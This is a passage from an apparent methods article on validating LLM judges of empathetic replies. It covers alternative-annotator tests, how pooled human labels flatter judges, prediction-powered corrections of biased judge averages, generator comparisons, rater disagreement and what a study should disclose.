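The judge wins against a rater if *a* is significantly greater than *b* − ε, after correcting for multiple tests. It passes if it wins against at least half of the raters. The margin ε is included because the judge is cheaper than a human rater. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers, since replacing an expert saves the most money. A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the experts it replaces.

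One of their ten datasets concerns emotional support. Experts answered ten questions about replies to posts by queer young people. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both passed overall, but results varied by question. All six models passed on sensitivity, only one or two passed on each of five other questions, and none passed on the remaining four. The models often failed on questions that required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. These models are old, but their uneven results are a good reason to test empathy and appropriateness separately.

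The test is weak when human raters give nearly all replies the same score. In a set of news summaries, 89% had a majority score of 5 for consistency, so a judge that always answered 5 would have passed. Empathy ratings of polite, fluent replies could cluster in the same way. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to replies with rarer scores.

Their method also needs the same people to rate many of the same replies, and crowdworkers often rate only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removed this requirement. The test repeatedly draws three human ratings for each reply, replaces one with the judge's score and recalculates the agreement. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than a tenth. If human agreement is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60 and may rise to 0.66, so agreement with the judge included must stay above 0.34, with allowance for sampling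 error.

Across 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs, and in 95 when each used its best prompting method. Passing depended more on the dataset than on the judge. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a judge answering at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1.

A judge that passes this test can still give misleading averages. For example, a judge that scores every reply 0.6 points above the human consensus may be closer to the other raters than a person whose ratings scatter by a point on either side of it. Averaging over many replies cancels out the person's errors but leaves the judge's average 0.6 points too high.

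### How pooled ratings flatter a judge

Researchers usually measure how well a judge agrees with a pooled label, such as the median of several human ratings, and compare that with how well the humans agree with one another. This favours the judge, because pooling removes much of the noise from the label, while each human is compared with other individuals' noisy ratings.

If any two raters' scores correlate at r, one rater's expected correlation with the average of K others is

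r × √K / √(1 + (K − 1) × r)

If the ratings of two people correlate at r = 0.25, one person's ratings should correlate at about 0.43 with the average of K = 8 other people's. A judge that correlates at 0.35 with that average would therefore do worse than a person on the same comparison, even though 0.35 is higher than the 0.25 between two people.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this pattern in ratings of software texts. For code readability, a judge's agreement with the median of nine raters was 0.28, and the raters' agreement with one another was 0.23. When the researchers compared each rater with the median of the other eight, human agreement rose to 0.40. The judge's apparent lead disappeared, although the raters' new lead was not statistically significant. Kumar and colleagues' comparison of judge and experts was uneven in the same way.

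He and colleagues also separated the items by how much the raters agreed, since one overall figure mixes clear cases with disputed ones. GPT-4-turbo did much worse than a human rater on code summaries that people agreed about, but it seemed to do far better than one on the most disputed summaries, where its agreement on whether the summary covered the right content was 0.43 higher.

That lead was misleading too. Choosing items because the raters disagreed guarantees low human agreement on them, while the judge's ratings didn't affect the choice. When a human rater took the judge's place and only the other raters' scores were used to pick the disputed items, that person also appeared to lead, by 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python. A fairer method uses one group of raters to sort the items and another to measure agreement, which requires at least six raters per item.

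Newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better. The study covers only software texts, so its figures don't apply to empathy, but the arithmetic of pooling still does. An empathy study can report the judge's agreement alongside a held-out person's, for clear replies and for disputed ones.

### Correcting an average

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, accepts that the judge is biased and measures the bias. As *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, a small set with human ratings reveals the judge's systematic error, and a much larger set with only the judge's scores adds precision. The basic estimate, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for yes-or-no verdicts, also works for scores:

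corrected mean = judge's mean on the large set − average of (judge − human) on the rated set

Suppose a judge's ratings average 4.4 on 2,000 replies. On a separate random sample of 200, the judge's ratings average 4.3 and human ratings average 3.7. The judge's ratings are 0.6 points too high on average, so the corrected mean is 4.4 − 0.6 = 3.8.

The uncertainty comes from both sets. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the differences between judge and human have one of 0.9, the 95% interval is

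± 1.96 × √(0.6² / 2,000 + 0.9² / 200) = ± 0.13

Without the judge, the 200 human ratings give a mean of 3.7. If their standard deviation is 1.0, the interval is ± 1.96 × 1.0 / √200 = ± 0.14. Adding the 2,000 judge scores barely narrows it. Collecting about 36 more human ratings would have given the same precision.

Scoring more replies with this judge would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 differences. Even an unlimited number of judge scores would leave the interval at ±0.12. With a better judge, whose differences had a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval would shrink to ±0.07, as precise as about 700 human ratings. The weaker judge's mean still needs correcting, because the uncorrected value of 4.4 is well above the human average but would have an interval of only ±0.03.

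A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's scores less weight when they are less informative. Arawjo uses a formula for how many human ratings the combined data are then worth:

effective human ratings = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n / N))

Here n is the number of rated replies, N is the total number of replies and ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores. The standard deviations in the example imply a ρ of 0.46 and a ρ² of 0.21, so the 200 ratings give an average about as precise as 247 ratings would without the judge. With a ρ² of 0.4, the equivalent would be about 314. Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using a judge whose ρ² is below 0.2.

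By that standard, judges of empathy are often marginal. The correlations of 0.47 to 0.50 for single replies in MentalAlign-70k give a ρ² of 0.22 to 0.25. Arawjo also advises rating everything by hand unless people would reach "substantial" agreement, usually a kappa of at least 0.61. The experts in Kumar and colleagues' study fell just short of this, with a median of 0.58. For a study of a few hundred replies, human ratings alone may be simpler.

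The correction is needed even when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, tests on uncorrected scores from biased judges produced false findings most often when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because such judges have so little random error that even a small bias looks statistically significant.

The corrected mean is only as good as the human ratings. If crowdworkers supplied the ratings, the mean estimates how crowdworkers would rate the replies, which may differ from how experts or recipients would. If the raters also saw the hidden label, the mean still includes the penalty for information that the generator lacked.

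### Comparing two generators

Bias does the most damage when the judge is more lenient to one generator than to the other. Suppose the 4.4 belongs to generator A, and generator B averages 4.2 on its own 2,000 replies. The judge overrates A's replies by 0.6 points but B's by only 0.2, perhaps because A writes longer ones. If the standard deviations are the same for both and the samples are independent, the results are:

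| Method | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | 4.4 | 4.2 | +0.2 ± 0.04 |
| A's correction used for both | 3.8 | 3.6 | +0.2 ± 0.04 |
| Separate corrections | 3.8 | 4.0 | −0.2 ± 0.18 |

Using one correction for both generators makes each average look more realistic, but the correction cancels out when the averages are subtracted. The false lead therefore remains, and its interval stays misleadingly narrow. Separate corrections put B ahead by slightly more than the margin of error. Rating both generators' replies to the same messages would probably narrow the interval, because some of the variation comes from the messages.

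Unequal leniency can also hide an improvement. In a demonstration with synthetic data, Arawjo describes a developer who instructs a system to write more plainly, which shortens its answers. The judge favours longer answers, so it scores the two versions almost equally, with a difference of −0.08 points on a 25-point scale. Correcting the judge's scores with human ratings of 15 answers from each version gives a difference of +1.43 points, close to the true gain of 1.5. The judge's absolute agreement with the human ratings was 0.83, so an ordinary check would not have revealed the problem.

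Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a real example with biology questions that had known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

| Method | Gemma's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| One set of error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
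| Separate prediction-powered corrections | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

The shared correction made the error worse. Its formula divides by Youden's J, the share of right answers the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. A J of 0 means the judge does no better than chance. J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch between the models. The separate corrections put the right model ahead but overstated its lead, and their interval did not contain the true value. Fiedler advises weakening the claim when a judge is this poor, rather than searching for a formula that might support it.

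A judge with the same error rates for both generators can still understate the gap between them. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, Luo and Gao (2026) show that for yes-or-no verdicts, the expected measured difference is J times the true one. With a J of 0.5, an improvement of ten percentage points would be measured as five on average. They recommend estimating the error rates again whenever the prompt, the judge model, the guidelines or the system under test changes.

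### When people have good reasons to disagree

So far the human average has been the target, but raters sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose 20 people rate "You must be so proud!" as a reply to the promotion message. Ten give it a 5 because it names the feeling, and ten give it a 2 because it sounds like a stock phrase. The mean is 3.5, which doesn't reflect either group's opinion.

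A researcher can instead compare the whole distribution of ratings with the probabilities that the judge assigns to the scale points. One suitable measure is the *earth mover's distance*, the average number of points by which ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. On a scale from 1 to 5,

distance = Σ |H(s) − J(s)|, for s = 1 to 4

where H(s) and J(s) are the shares of human and judge ratings at or below s.

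| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 3.5 | – |
| Judge 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Judge 2 | 40% | 10% | 0% | 50% | 3.6 | 0.1 |

Judge 1 has the right mean but doesn't show that raters are split. Judge 2 reproduces their opinions much better, although its mean is slightly off. Comparing judges this way takes many ratings per reply. With 20 raters, a share of 50% is uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way, so the method suits a small set of important replies. Asking some raters to score the same replies again a week later would help separate real differences of opinion from carelessness.

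Raters from different groups may also disagree. Omar and colleagues suggest running their test within each group, and tried this on ratings of chatbot safety from 13 overlapping demographic groups. Four judges passed when all ratings were combined, but only one passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. When group information is missing, a stricter version of the test also fails a judge that makes ratings noticeably *more* consistent, because such a judge would hide real variation. They leave comparing whole distributions to future work.

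Minority ratings also sometimes deserve extra weight. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a single rater who recognises offensive language that the majority misses. Similarly, a lone rater who notices that a friendly reply dismisses a person's problem may be right.

### What to disclose

"The emotion was hidden" is too vague a description of a test. The generator might have received the written situation, which can reveal the label, and the judge might have received anything from the reply alone to the whole record. A published study should include at least the following:

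| Subject | Details to report |
|---|---|
| Generator | Model version, settings and full prompt; whether its input included the label, the situation, audio or earlier messages |
| Judge | Model version, settings and full prompt; whether its input included the label, the situation, a reference reply, earlier scores or later messages |
| Human raters | Who they were, their instructions and training, and what they saw |
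| Sample | How the researchers chose it, the number of replies per generator and emotion, and which replies they used to adjust the prompt |
| Human agreement | Results for each quality, the number of ratings per reply, and whether the researchers used the mean or the median |
| Judge's error | Leniency and correlation with human ratings, for each generator |
| Results | Uncorrected and corrected averages, the correction method, and intervals that include the uncertainty in the correction |

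If the judge's prompt contains sample ratings, the study should report them too. Ahmad and colleagues recommend also giving the standard deviation across different sets of samples and the result from a prompt without samples. If the judge saw the emotion label, the study should also report how much the scores changed when the researchers removed or swapped it.

For the promotion example, the central disclosure could be as short as this:

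The generator received only the opening message. The human raters received the opening message and the reply, and the judge received both along with the speaker's emotion word, "proud". None of them received the written situation or the original listener's answer.
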